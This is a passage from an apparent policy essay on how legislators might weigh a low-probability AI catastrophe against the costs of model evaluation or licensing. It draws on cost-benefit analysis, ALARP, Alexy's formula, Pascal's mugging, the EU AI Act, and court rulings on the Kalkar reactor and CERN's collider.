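At a risk of 1 in 1,000, evaluation is worth 20 times what it costs, and the licence is worth less than it costs. The last row matters when the risk is a little higher. At 1 in 500, the licence provides $6 billion of safety for $5 billion, so it is better than no rule. But evaluation alone provides $2 billion of safety for $50 million, a larger surplus. If we compare the licence only with no rule, we credit it with safety that evaluation would have provided anyway.

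This rule is attractive because the legislator doesn't need to know the exact probability, only whether it is above or below the break-even point. If one expert puts the probability at 1 in 200 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000, their estimates differ by a factor of 50. Both should still support evaluation, but only the first should support the licence.

The result also depends on the value assigned to a life. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, valued a death at £1,336,800 in 2003, according to its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*. If the legislator used $2 million instead of $10 million, the break-even probability for evaluation would rise to 1 in 4,000. Timing can also matter if a rule costs money now and prevents deaths much later. HSE discounts future costs at 3.5 per cent a year but health and safety benefits at only 1.5 per cent, because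 it expects people to value safety more as they grow richer. Safety benefits of $1 billion in 20 years are worth $742 million today when discounted at 1.5 per cent, compared with $503 million at 3.5 per cent.

The main objection is that the rule treats a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of losing a million people as exactly as bad as losing 1,000 people every year. A country can absorb 1,000 deaths a year, and most countries lose more than that on the roads. A million deaths at once might overwhelm its hospitals and perhaps its government. Liberals object from the other side that the rule favours coercion even when a law's benefits exceed its costs by a single dollar, which eliminates the presumption of liberty. Both groups of critics want extra weight on one side, either the risk of catastrophe or the burden on liberty.

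### Feinberg's sliding scale

In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg argued that the graver a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be to justify prohibiting the conduct that risks it. He also considered the conduct's value, both to the person who engages in it and to others, and held that the more valuable it is, the more reasonable it is to run the risk.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, use two examples to illustrate why the value of conduct matters. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent almost all road deaths but make cars nearly useless. An electric surgical tool would be safer but pointless if the manufacturer reduced its power until it no longer worked.

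In the running example, a million deaths is so grave a harm that even a low probability of it can justify regulation under Feinberg's rule. Mandatory evaluation is easy to justify because the models still reach their users, so little of the value of AI development is lost. The licence holds back useful models along with dangerous ones, so under the same rule there is a reason against it as well as a reason for it, and the legislator has to decide which is stronger.

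She can at least do this without putting a price on anybody's life. Under the rule, she also considers a model's benefits, so a model that helps design vaccines can be allowed more risk than one that writes advertisements.

But Feinberg tells her only whether each consideration counts for or against a restriction, not how much weight to give it. He doesn't say how much less probable a catastrophe can be, if it would be twice as deadly, and still justify the same burden. If the answer is half as probable, she is back to multiplying probability by harm. If it is something else, she has to find the figure herself, and two people who apply the rule in good faith can reach opposite verdicts on the licence.

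Feinberg also thought it reasonable to run risks up to the point of "clear and present danger" for the sake of extremely valuable conduct. Developers will say that their work is extremely valuable. But tests are most useful before a danger is clear, and a legislator who waited until it was present might have no time left to require them.

### Gross disproportion

British safety law deliberately favours safety over cost. Employers must reduce many risks as far as is "reasonably practicable", a standard that engineers call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), was about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal, quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of the precaution, and could refuse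 the precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them".

HSE's checklist shows how to calculate this. The company divides the cost of a precaution by its benefits, and if the result is greater than a "disproportion factor", the company need not take the precaution. In HSE's example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

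There is no fixed method for choosing the factor. HSE reports a rule of thumb from a 1987 inquiry into a nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The licence costs 1.7 times its benefits, so it passes with any of these factors. The step from evaluation to the licence costs about 2.5 times its benefits, which passes with a factor of 3 or 10 but fails with 2.

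The right factor for an AI catastrophe isn't obvious. If a disaster that would kill one person in 8,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year, each person's chance of dying in it is 1 in 8 million. That low risk suggests a factor of 2. But HSE also expects companies to consider the scale of a major accident, which suggests a factor closer to 10.

Favouring precaution in this way makes sense when a company endangers other people for its own gain. The people at risk get the benefit of the doubt, and the company has to prove that a precaution is excessive. The legislature must still justify the general duty first, as it must with a licence.

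However, a legislature that borrowed the method for AI would have to change it, because HSE counts only the costs that the company bears. The calculation would leave out costs to customers and harm to patients waiting for a better diagnosis. If customers bore $4 billion of the licence's $5 billion cost, only $1 billion would count, and the licence would pass even without a disproportion factor.

HSE's treatment of uncertainty would also have the strange effect of making developers spend more on a danger when less is known about it. If the figures in a calculation could be wrong by a factor of three, and the company has not used the most cautious ones, HSE accepts that a measure is excessive only if the ratio of its costs to its benefits is at least three times the disproportion factor. AI experts disagree by a factor of a hundred. Suppose the best guess of the risk is 1 in 100,000 a year,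 while some experts say 1 in 1,000. On the best guess, the licence costs 167 times its benefits, which is 17 times the highest usual factor. By HSE's reasoning, that would still not prove the licence excessive, because the ratio would have to be 100 times the factor.

Gross disproportion has critics in Britain too. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* calls the country an outlier for using it and recommends asking simply what is proportionate. Its list of considerations includes whether a precaution would prevent a desirable activity, which is close to Feinberg's concern. In one of its examples, engineers added expensive air filters to a reactor design, which cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

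The filters are stronger evidence against how companies apply the standard than against the standard itself. A negligible benefit multiplied by ten is still negligible, so anyone who had done the calculation could have rejected the filters. The review reports that most nuclear operators rely on qualitative arguments and seldom calculate the costs.

The standard's legal basis is also disputed. In a 2011 case, a Supreme Court judge called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, identifies the case as *Quantum v Baker*. Nail's law firm proposed a test almost identical to the one in the review. The government has promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK Government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. But Wangmo (2026), in *Government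 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that some of the promised clarifications about risk were more than 90 days late.

### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy designed a formula for courts that have to balance one constitutional principle against another. He set it out in the postscript to the English edition of *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (2002). Each side of the scale gets a score:

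seriousness × general importance of the principle × reliability of the evidence.

The judge divides the score for the burden by the score for the protection. The burden is too heavy if the result is above 1, and the law stands if it is below 1. If it is exactly 1, the legislature may choose.

Seriousness is rated light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). The numbers double because Alexy thinks each further interference with a right is harder to justify than the last. Certain evidence counts in full, plausible evidence counts for half, and a claim that is "not evidently false" counts for a quarter.

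Alexy uses tobacco rules to illustrate the grades of interference. Making manufacturers print health warnings interferes lightly with their business. Banning cigarette machines and limiting sales to certain shops would interfere moderately, and banning tobacco altogether would interfere seriously. By analogy, a duty to evaluate an AI model probably interferes lightly. A licensing requirement interferes moderately if officials grant most applications quickly, and seriously if they often refuse or take months.

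If life and freedom of trade have the same general importance, and the burden is certain, the results for a serious harm are these:

| Burden on developers | Danger "not evidently false" | Danger plausible | Danger certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 1, tie | 0.5, law stands | 0.25, law stands |
| Moderate (2) | 2, law fails | 1, tie | 0.5, law stands |
| Serious (4) | 4, law fails | 2, law fails | 1, tie |

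Evaluation therefore passes in every column. The licence fails unless the evidence is fairly good or the burden is fairly mild. Alexy thinks life has more general importance than freedom of action, and if the judge gives it double weight, every result in the table halves. A licence that imposes a moderate burden would then pass on plausible evidence, and one that imposes a serious burden would tie.

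Anyone who uses the formula must state each rating, so others can see exactly where they disagree. The formula also fits a sensible intuition, which Alexy states explicitly, that a heavier interference needs better evidence.

The scale's maximum is too low for catastrophes, though. One preventable death is serious enough to score 4, the same as a million deaths or human extinction. Alexy allows for a finer scale of nine grades, from 1 to 256, but that only raises the maximum. Evidence also never counts for less than a quarter, so a serious danger that is "not evidently false" always scores at least 1, which is enough to tie with a light burden. A legislature could therefore require developers to spend a little money on any imaginable disaster that nobody had disproved.

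The formula also has no natural place for probability. Reliability measures how good the evidence is, not how likely the harm is. We can be completely certain, for example, that each ticket in a fair lottery has a one-in-a-million chance. A judge who enters "serious" for the harm and "certain" for the evidence therefore treats a one-in-a-million risk of death as a certain death. She could more sensibly rate the protection as light because the law reduces the chance of death so little, but then the result depends almost entirely on that rating, which the formula does not help her choose.

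These faults matter less for courts than for legislatures. A judge who finds a tie leaves the choice to the legislature, as courts often should, but the legislature still has to make it.

### Maximin and the anti-catastrophe principle

Maximin, which Tokson recommends for AI, means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. It appeals most to people who think the probabilities are guesswork, because it doesn't use them.

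The economist John Harsanyi explained in 1975 why ignoring probabilities is a bad idea. Suppose you live in New York and can choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and a much better one in Chicago, but you have to fly to Chicago and the plane might crash. Under maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes, you should stay in New York however safe the plane is, because dying is worse than being bored.

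Maximin gives an even odder result in the running example. Neither law removes the danger completely, so the worst outcome is a $10 trillion catastrophe with no rule, the same catastrophe plus $50 million with evaluation, and the catastrophe plus $5 billion with the licence. Taken literally, maximin favours having no rule, because it doesn't count making a disaster less likely as a benefit. It would favour a total ban on frontier models if the ban was certain to remove the danger and cost less than $10 trillion, whether the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

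Tokson avoids both results by departing from the literal rule. He holds that regulation is justified if it "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk", so he counts a reduction in probability as a benefit. The word "meaningful" implies a minimum level of risk, but he doesn't say what it is.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a narrower rule called the anti-catastrophe principle. It applies only to potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can reliably estimate. Regulators should then try to eliminate the worst outcomes, while still considering the costs. Sunstein rejects precaution as a general policy because regulation creates dangers too. A licensing requirement for AI models might delay one that would have helped contain a natural epidemic. Someone who opposed every policy that could end in disaster would therefore have to oppose both requiring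 the licence and releasing the model.

Whether Sunstein's principle applies to the example depends on how much the legislator trusts her figure of 1 in 1,000. If she trusts it, she doesn't need the principle and can go back to expected costs. If she thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, she first has to decide whether the danger is plausible enough to act on. If it is, she can compare what each law costs per percentage point of risk removed. Evaluation costs $5 million per point. The further 20 points that the licence removes cost almost $250 million each, about 50 times as much. Sunstein's attention to cost gives her a good reason to start with evaluation, but his principle does not set a maximum price per point.

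Other arguments for precaution leave the same gap. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law obliges states to reduce the threat of human extinction from AI even though scientists disagree about its probability. A legislator who accepts this obligation still has to work out whether meeting it requires spending $50 million a year or $5 billion.

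### When the rules disagree

At a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the verdicts are as follows:

| Rule | Evaluation | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost and benefit | Passes | Fails |
| Feinberg's sliding scale | Passes | Unclear |
| Gross disproportion, with a factor of 10 | Passes | Passes |
| Alexy's formula, if the danger is plausible and both principles are equally important | Passes | Ties if the burden is moderate, fails if it is serious |
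| Literal maximin | Fails | Fails |
| Anti-catastrophe principle, if it applies | Passes | Depends on how much cost is acceptable |

The case for evaluation is strong, because hardly anyone would literally apply the only rule that rejects it, but the case for the licence depends on which rule is chosen.

A legislator could reasonably start with expected costs, then openly give one side extra weight and explain why. A good reason to give safety extra weight is that the people who would die never accepted the risk, and the developer could not compensate their families. But this reason applies only when weighing safety against costs that fall on the developer. Customers who wait longer for a useful model haven't endangered anyone, so the legislator should count their losses in full.

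This changes the result. Allowing costs of up to ten times the benefit is the same as counting each dollar of cost as ten cents. If developers bear $1 billion of the licence's cost and customers bear $4 billion, discounting only the developers' share gives a total of $4.1 billion. That exceeds the expected benefit of $3 billion, so the licence fails at a probability of 1 in 1,000, even though the law heavily favours safety. It would pass if officials worked fast enough to halve the customers' losses, at least compared with having no rule.

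### How much risk may remain under the EU AI Act

European lawmakers have argued over how much risk may remain in "high-risk" AI systems, such as loan software. Article 9 of the AI Act governs this, since providers have to manage the risks but cannot remove them all. In its 2021 draft, the European Commission wanted providers to reduce risks "as far as possible".

Suppose loan software wrongly rejects 1 applicant in 1,000. A second check would halve the errors for €1 million, and a third would remove a few more for another €1 million. If "as far as possible" is read literally, the provider has to pay for the third check, and then for a fourth.

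Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that this standard is unworkable, citing the example of medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers weigh costs against safety. The revised guidance for Europe required them to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations". The bodies that certified devices then complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk. Companies still weighed costs, but the strict rule gave them a reason to hide it, and some consultants advised them to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

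In practice, a manufacturer could stop reducing risk once it had matched the "state of the art", which often meant what good companies in the industry were doing. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this gives those companies too much influence over how much risk society bears. They mention that Google announced it would "recalibrate" the AI risk it was willing to accept, to keep up with OpenAI.

The European Parliament proposed requiring providers to reduce risks to a level "reasonably judged to be acceptable". Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred this, and thought Britain's ALARP standard might be better still. They accept that the strict wording has some merit, because providers have a commercial interest in deciding every doubtful question in favour of lower costs, and a demanding standard may discourage them from doing so. They would address this by tilting the balance towards safety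 and involving regulators and the people affected in deciding what is acceptable.

The final Act left the matter unsettled, dropping "as far as possible" from the relevant paragraph without adopting "reasonably". The text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" and that providers reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible". Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads this as a gross disproportion test, although Article 9 does not use the phrase. He adds that the acceptable level of risk should fall as technology improves, because a company can no longer excuse a fault once its competitors have learned to fix it. Some other legal scholars think the wording allows an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* criticises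 the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis.

The draft European standard does not specify acceptable levels of risk, though a technical standard could have done so. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk themselves, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft was open for public comment until 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the changes described in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* include later dates for the high-risk rules.

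Letting providers decide what risk is acceptable might work for loan software, because regulators can count the errors and tighten the rules. It would work poorly for catastrophes, because a developer that would pay for only a small part of a $10 trillion disaster has a strong incentive to set a lenient standard, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

### Lives and liberty on one scale

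Some people reject this weighing because they think liberty and lives can't be measured on the same scale. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared balancing of this kind to asking "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". HSE's figures show why people are uneasy. HSE valued a slight injury at £300, so on its scale 4,456 cuts and bruises are as bad as one death, but few people would let someone die to spare others any number of bruises.

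But we can often compare things without a common unit. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that nobody can say by how much Mozart was more or less creative than Michelangelo, but anyone can see that Mozart was more creative than a terrible painter. Similarly, a legislator may be unable to say how many lives a free press is worth but still be sure that a month's paperwork for a company matters less than 100 deaths.

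She can also set out the choice without putting a price on life. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, evaluation would save an average of 100 lives a year for $50 million, and the developer would still decide whether to release its model. The licence would save another 200 lives a year for a further $4.95 billion, or about $25 million each, and an official would decide on release. In accepting or rejecting the licence, she judges whether saving those 200 lives a year justifies the extra burden. She can't avoid the choice by refusing to compare the two, because one of the laws, or neither, will be in force next year.

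The objection does show that she should consider liberty separately from the cost estimate. The $5 billion covers delay and lost benefits, but not the power that officials gain over what people may build and publish. An official could use that power to favour a friendly company or to block a model that gives unwelcome answers about the government. Some rules, such as one letting the state read everyone's private conversations with a chatbot, may be wrong whatever their costs and benefits, and she should rule those out before weighing the rest.

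For the rest, she can ask how bad the loss of liberty would have to be to change the result. At 1 in 1,000, the licence costs more than the extra safety is worth, so any loss of liberty strengthens the case against it. At 1 in 100, moving from evaluation to the licence would bring $20 billion of extra safety for $4.95 billion. Someone who still opposed the licence because of the power it gives officials would have to value avoiding that power at more than $15 billion a year, or about 1,500 lives.

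## Very low probability against a high cost of compliance

At a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, evaluation was worth 20 times what it cost. Suppose instead that the legislator's best estimate is 1 in a million. The expected harm is then $10 million a year. Evaluation removes a tenth of that, so it prevents $1 million of expected harm a year at a cost of $50 million. On average it would save one life every ten years, at $500 million a life, which is fifty times the figure US regulators use. The licence does far worse, preventing $3 million of expected harm at a cost of $5 billion.

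A safety regulator who accepted costs of up to ten times the benefit would still reject both laws. Alexy's formula produces a tie for the evaluation law only because it gives even the weakest evidence a weight of one quarter.

If the legislator trusts her estimate, then, she should drop the law. Someone who still wants it could argue that the disaster would be much worse than a million deaths, or that the estimate is wrong. (The tests might also catch $49 million worth of ordinary faults every year, but the law would then need a different stated aim.)

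### Pascal's mugging

Suppose the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. At $10 million a life, the harm is $80 quadrillion. Reducing a one-in-a-million chance of that by a tenth is worth $8 billion a year, which easily justifies the $50 million cost of evaluation and even justifies the cost of the licence. If the law's defender also counts a trillion people who would never be born, evaluation is worth its cost at a probability of about 1 in 20 billion. The case for the law has become stronger only because the defender assumed a larger loss, without any new evidence about AI.

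Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a 2009 article by Nick Bostrom. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a much larger reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a chance he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. A state that reasoned this way could justify any burden by describing a terrible enough disaster, so the presumption of liberty would no longer protect anyone.

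In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, uses this objection against AI regulation. He complains that people invoke the end of humanity to shut down debate about what a policy costs. He would set aside the cost-benefit calculation and require empirical evidence that the problem exists, along with evidence that the proposed rule would solve it.

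The second demand is the suitability test, which any law should meet. The first is harder to apply. If it means waiting for a catastrophe, it rules out every precaution against a catastrophe we couldn't recover from. Broughel doesn't seem to want that. He would accept legal limits on access to AI software likely to give people easy ways to produce dangerous pathogens, and evidence of that likelihood can exist before anybody dies.

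Narayanan and Kapoor make a related complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Some people give extinction an almost unlimited negative value because it would prevent all future lives, so they rank it above every other problem, however unlikely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a minute chance of eternal happiness makes belief in God rational. They add that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1 per cent risk seems to call for drastic measures. But 1 per cent is not a minute chance, and their main objection to the figure is that nobody has the evidence to support it, which would apply equally to a figure of 30 per cent.

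*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a principle like Feinberg's sliding scale. It answers the mugging objection by arguing that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That is true of the expert panels, whose median estimates are several per cent by 2100. But this argument doesn't help a legislator who has looked at the evidence and put the probability at one in a million.

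*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers whether its own concern about tiny risks would forbid people to drop a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but nobody can describe how it would, either. Not dropping it therefore seems just as likely to end the world, and the two fears cancel out. The case of the mugger who promises Pascal a vast reward for his wallet is similar, since he might equally punish Pascal for handing it over.

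The fears about AI don't cancel out so neatly, because people can describe how a model might help an attacker. But when the probability is very low, the legislator has to look hard at whether the rule could itself cause a disaster, the kind of danger Sunstein warned about. The licence cuts a one-in-a-million annual risk by 30 per cent, or about 1 in 3 million a year. If delaying useful models created the same chance of an equally deadly disaster, the licence would save no lives on balance. Broughel also worries that bans and pauses would hold back careful developers while malicious ones carried on. Both objections apply less to evaluation, because it keeps few models from their users.

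### A threshold for ignoring danger

A simpler defence against the mugger is to ignore dangers below a certain probability. Lawyers call such a cut-off a de minimis threshold, and it can be set by probability or by amount of harm. If the threshold were 1 in 10,000 a year, the legislator could dismiss the one-in-a-million catastrophe without asking how many people it would kill. Developers would know which dangers they had to address, and officials could spend their time on more likely ones.

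As McCarthy's toxic river illustrates, the threshold has to apply to the probability of the disaster, not to each person's chance of dying in it. Even when the risk in the running example was 1 in 1,000 a year, each person's chance of dying was only 1 in 8 million. Disregarding individual risks below one in a million would therefore mean disregarding a danger that kills 1,000 people a year on average.

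Dividing up the danger causes a similar problem. Suppose the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year and comes equally from 20 releases. Each release carries a risk of 1 in 20,000, which is below the threshold, so an official who examined them one at a time would exempt all 20. Treating each pathogen or each month as a separate danger could have the same result.

Small annual risks also accumulate over time. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of getting through thirty years safely is 0.9999 to the power of 30, or about 0.997, which leaves a 0.3 per cent chance of disaster. Over the same period, a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year grows to about 3 per cent, and a risk of one in a million a year grows to about 1 in 33,000. These calculations assume that the annual risk stays constant and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next.

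Compliance costs accumulate along with risk, so accumulated risk is not in itself a reason to regulate, though people sometimes offer it as one. If the risk is one in a million a year, thirty years of evaluation provides about $30 million of safety for $1.5 billion, which is still fifty times what the safety is worth. The accumulation of risk is an objection to probability thresholds that don't specify a period.

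A legislature could avoid most of these problems by applying the threshold to everything a rule covers, for as long as the rule is likely to last, but two faults would remain. It would give full weight to a danger just above the threshold and ignore one just below, although estimates of AI risk are nowhere near precise enough to tell them apart. A fixed threshold would also treat a thousand deaths like the end of humanity. If the legislature lowers the threshold for worse harms, it is weighing probability against harm again, and a large enough claimed harm can again justify high compliance costs, however unlikely that harm is.

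### Residual risk at Kalkar

German judges have dealt with the problem without choosing a number. *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG), concerned a nuclear plant at Kalkar with a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. The authorities had granted a first construction permit in 1972, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have it revoked. An appeal court thought parliament should have set more specific criteria for such a dangerous technology, and asked the Constitutional Court to decide.

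The statute allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The Constitutional Court upheld it and held that officials could license a reactor even though nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the worse the accident would be, the lower its probability had to be. Any risk remaining beyond the limits of practical reason was a "residual risk". The court traced this risk to the limits of human knowledge and held that all citizens had to bear it, because nobody in a technological society can escape it.

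The judges also rejected the idea that parliament should fix a rigid safety standard. A number written into the statute in 1978 would soon have been out of date, and they expected officials to keep adjusting the precautions as knowledge improved. Parliament had not yet examined the consequences of using fast breeders on a large scale, which the judges accepted because Kalkar was only a prototype, meant to inform a decision in the 1990s or later. But they said the constitution might oblige parliament to reconsider its original policy if new developments called it into question.

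The ruling limits how much risk the state may ask a citizen to accept, but it doesn't require the state to leave every residual risk alone. A parliament could still have chosen to spend more on reactor safety, or to have no reactors, subject to the rights of the companies involved. For AI, *Kalkar* therefore supports the claim that a government may allow frontier models without proof that they are safe. It gives much weaker support to a developer's claim that the government may not require tests.

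### The collider in court

Everyone in the *Kalkar* case agreed that plutonium can kill, but the lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider were about whether there was any danger at all. CERN, the European physics laboratory, built the collider near Geneva to smash protons together in a 27-kilometre ring, and a few people feared that it would create something that would consume the Earth.

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in the United States to stop the collider until the US government had met its duty to study the environmental effects. Their complaint, which the District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) summarises, described three ways the collider could destroy the world: a microscopic black hole, a runaway reaction that turned the planet into "strange" matter, and another set off by a magnetic monopole. The court dismissed the case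 without having to decide whether they were right about the physics. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009) explains that it did so partly because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the collider's cost. The Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) upheld the result on appeal. A plaintiff needs a "credible threat of harm", and a speculative fear doesn't count. An order against the US government also would not have stopped the collider, because CERN controlled it.

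The German court examined the substance more closely. A German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, wanted her government to press for limiting the collider's energy to a level that older machines had already used. She feared that black holes might destroy the planet in less than five years. The court refused to hear her complaint (BVerfG 2010).

The judges repeated that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and held that science must be able to rule out an apocalyptic outcome for practical purposes. If experts seriously discuss a way for such a disaster to happen, or cannot fully exclude one, the state must take precautions. But the person giving the warning must first explain how the disaster could happen. The complainant was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about," as quoted in *German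 fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). Some of her supporting ideas had never been published or even outlined, and the few scientists on her side claimed only that nobody had refuted their models.

The court also held that the size of the feared harm, the destruction of the Earth, did not excuse her from giving such an account. Otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by inventing a disaster to suit it. This is a good answer to Pascal's mugger, and better than a numerical threshold, because the problem with his promise is that he has no evidence for it, and offering a larger reward doesn't provide any.

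Warnings about AI would probably pass this test, at least those about biological weapons. Everyone agrees that some pathogens are deadly, as everyone agreed about plutonium, and researchers can measure whether a model helps a novice obtain one. The court also held that isolated warnings do not trigger a duty to investigate, but the warnings about AI are not isolated. A fear that a chatbot will become conscious and end the world would fail the test if it came with no explanation of how that could happen.

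### When the safety argument is wrong

According to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, a later challenge in Germany failed because CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008 showed that any hazard was impossible according to the science of the time. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that one of the physicists behind the safety case had put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. It would be reasonable to ignore a risk that small even with the whole planet at stake, but the chance that somebody has made a mistake in the physics is far greater.

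Ord and colleagues turn this point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. A report can only give the probability of X if A is true. The probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is the sum of two cases. The case where the report is sound contributes about one in a billion, and the case where it is flawed contributes 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

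A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is, if anything, too low. One estimate is that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists make mistakes too, even when lives depend on the answer. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test to release between 4 and 8 megatons. It released 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

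An older collider in New York is a closer parallel. Its safety case put the chance of creating dangerous strange matter below 2 in a billion a year, partly because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars. After the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument that the experts had missed. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion, so correcting the gap did not reveal a larger danger.

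Allowing for mistakes raises a tiny estimate because there is almost no room below it, whereas it could just as easily lower an estimate of 50 per cent as raise it. For AI, the effect can be large. Suppose a careful study puts the risk in the running example at one in a million a year, and that if the study is wrong, the risk is the 1 in 1,000 that the legislator first assumed.

| Chance that the study is wrong | Overall risk a year | Yearly value of removing a tenth of it |
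|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 | $11 million |
| 5% | About 1 in 20,000 | $51 million |
| 20% | About 1 in 5,000 | $201 million |

Evaluation costs $50 million, which is worth paying if there is at least a 5 per cent chance that the reassuring study is wrong. This is the best argument for keeping the law. It does not justify the licence, which costs more than it is worth even if the study is wrong.

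Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for mistakes, but they point out that the result must be a guess, because no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong. This matters less here than it would for a precise forecast, because the legislator only has to decide whether she would bet 19 to 1 that the study is right. Few people would make that bet on any single study of a technology that changes every few months.

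The figure for the risk if the study is wrong is easier to abuse. Someone could enter 50 per cent, and the mugger's argument would work again. Ord and colleagues used the formula to argue that CERN's safety report should not settle the question. If there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that the report was flawed, keeping the expected toll below 1,000 deaths required the chance of disaster given a flawed report to be below 0.15 per cent. Nobody had shown whether it was above or below that figure, or described a likely way for the disaster to happen. For AI, the 1 in 1,000 is at least in line with the estimates of experts who have thought about the danger and disagree with the study. The legislator should also make the correction only once. If she has already allowed for mistakes in reaching her one in a million, the first row of the table applies and evaluation fails.

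Adding a second argument can reduce the chance of error much faster than improving the first. CERN's defenders argued that black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge and so behave like those made by cosmic rays, and that any dangerous kind would already have destroyed certain dense stars. They could be wrong about the danger only if they were wrong on all three points. An AI developer could likewise show that its model gives novices no real help with pathogens, and separately that DNA suppliers would refuse the orders an attacker needs. If each argument has a 5 per cent chance of failing and the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25 per cent. The overall risk is then about 1 in 290,000 and evaluation is worth only $3.5 million, so the developer has a good case against the law.

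### Nothing, monitoring or a stricter rule

If nobody can give a coherent account of how a harm would happen, the legislator should impose nothing on developers, however large the harm. She should also reject a rule that seems as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one. If there is a coherent account but independent arguments put the risk very low, she should compare the rule's cost with the risk that remains after allowing for mistakes in those arguments, and drop the rule if the cost is clearly greater. Before dropping it, she should have the danger investigated. The BVerfG let Germany accept the collider's residual risk, but held that the state must use the available sources of knowledge and have experts analyse the danger. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk and another attack the assessment.

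Cheap monitoring suits a danger that people can explain but that is too unlikely to justify evaluation. If the chance of a mistake in the study is 1 per cent, a rule that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth up to $11 million a year. A duty to report incidents and the results of any tests developers already run would cost much less. If 20 companies each spent 333 hours a year on reporting, the official estimate for a proposed federal rule, the total cost at $100 an hour would be $666,000. The duty would cover that cost if it removed about 0.6 per cent of the risk, and it would help to show whether a stricter rule is needed. Governments likewise spend considerable sums on assessing the danger from asteroids, although Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large impact.

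Monitoring is useful only if the results can change the law, so the legislator should decide in advance what would reopen the question. In the running example, evaluation becomes worthwhile once the overall risk reaches 1 in 20,000. Several kinds of evidence could take it there:

- A test or an incident disproves something the safety argument relied on, for instance by showing that novices can follow a model's instructions after all.
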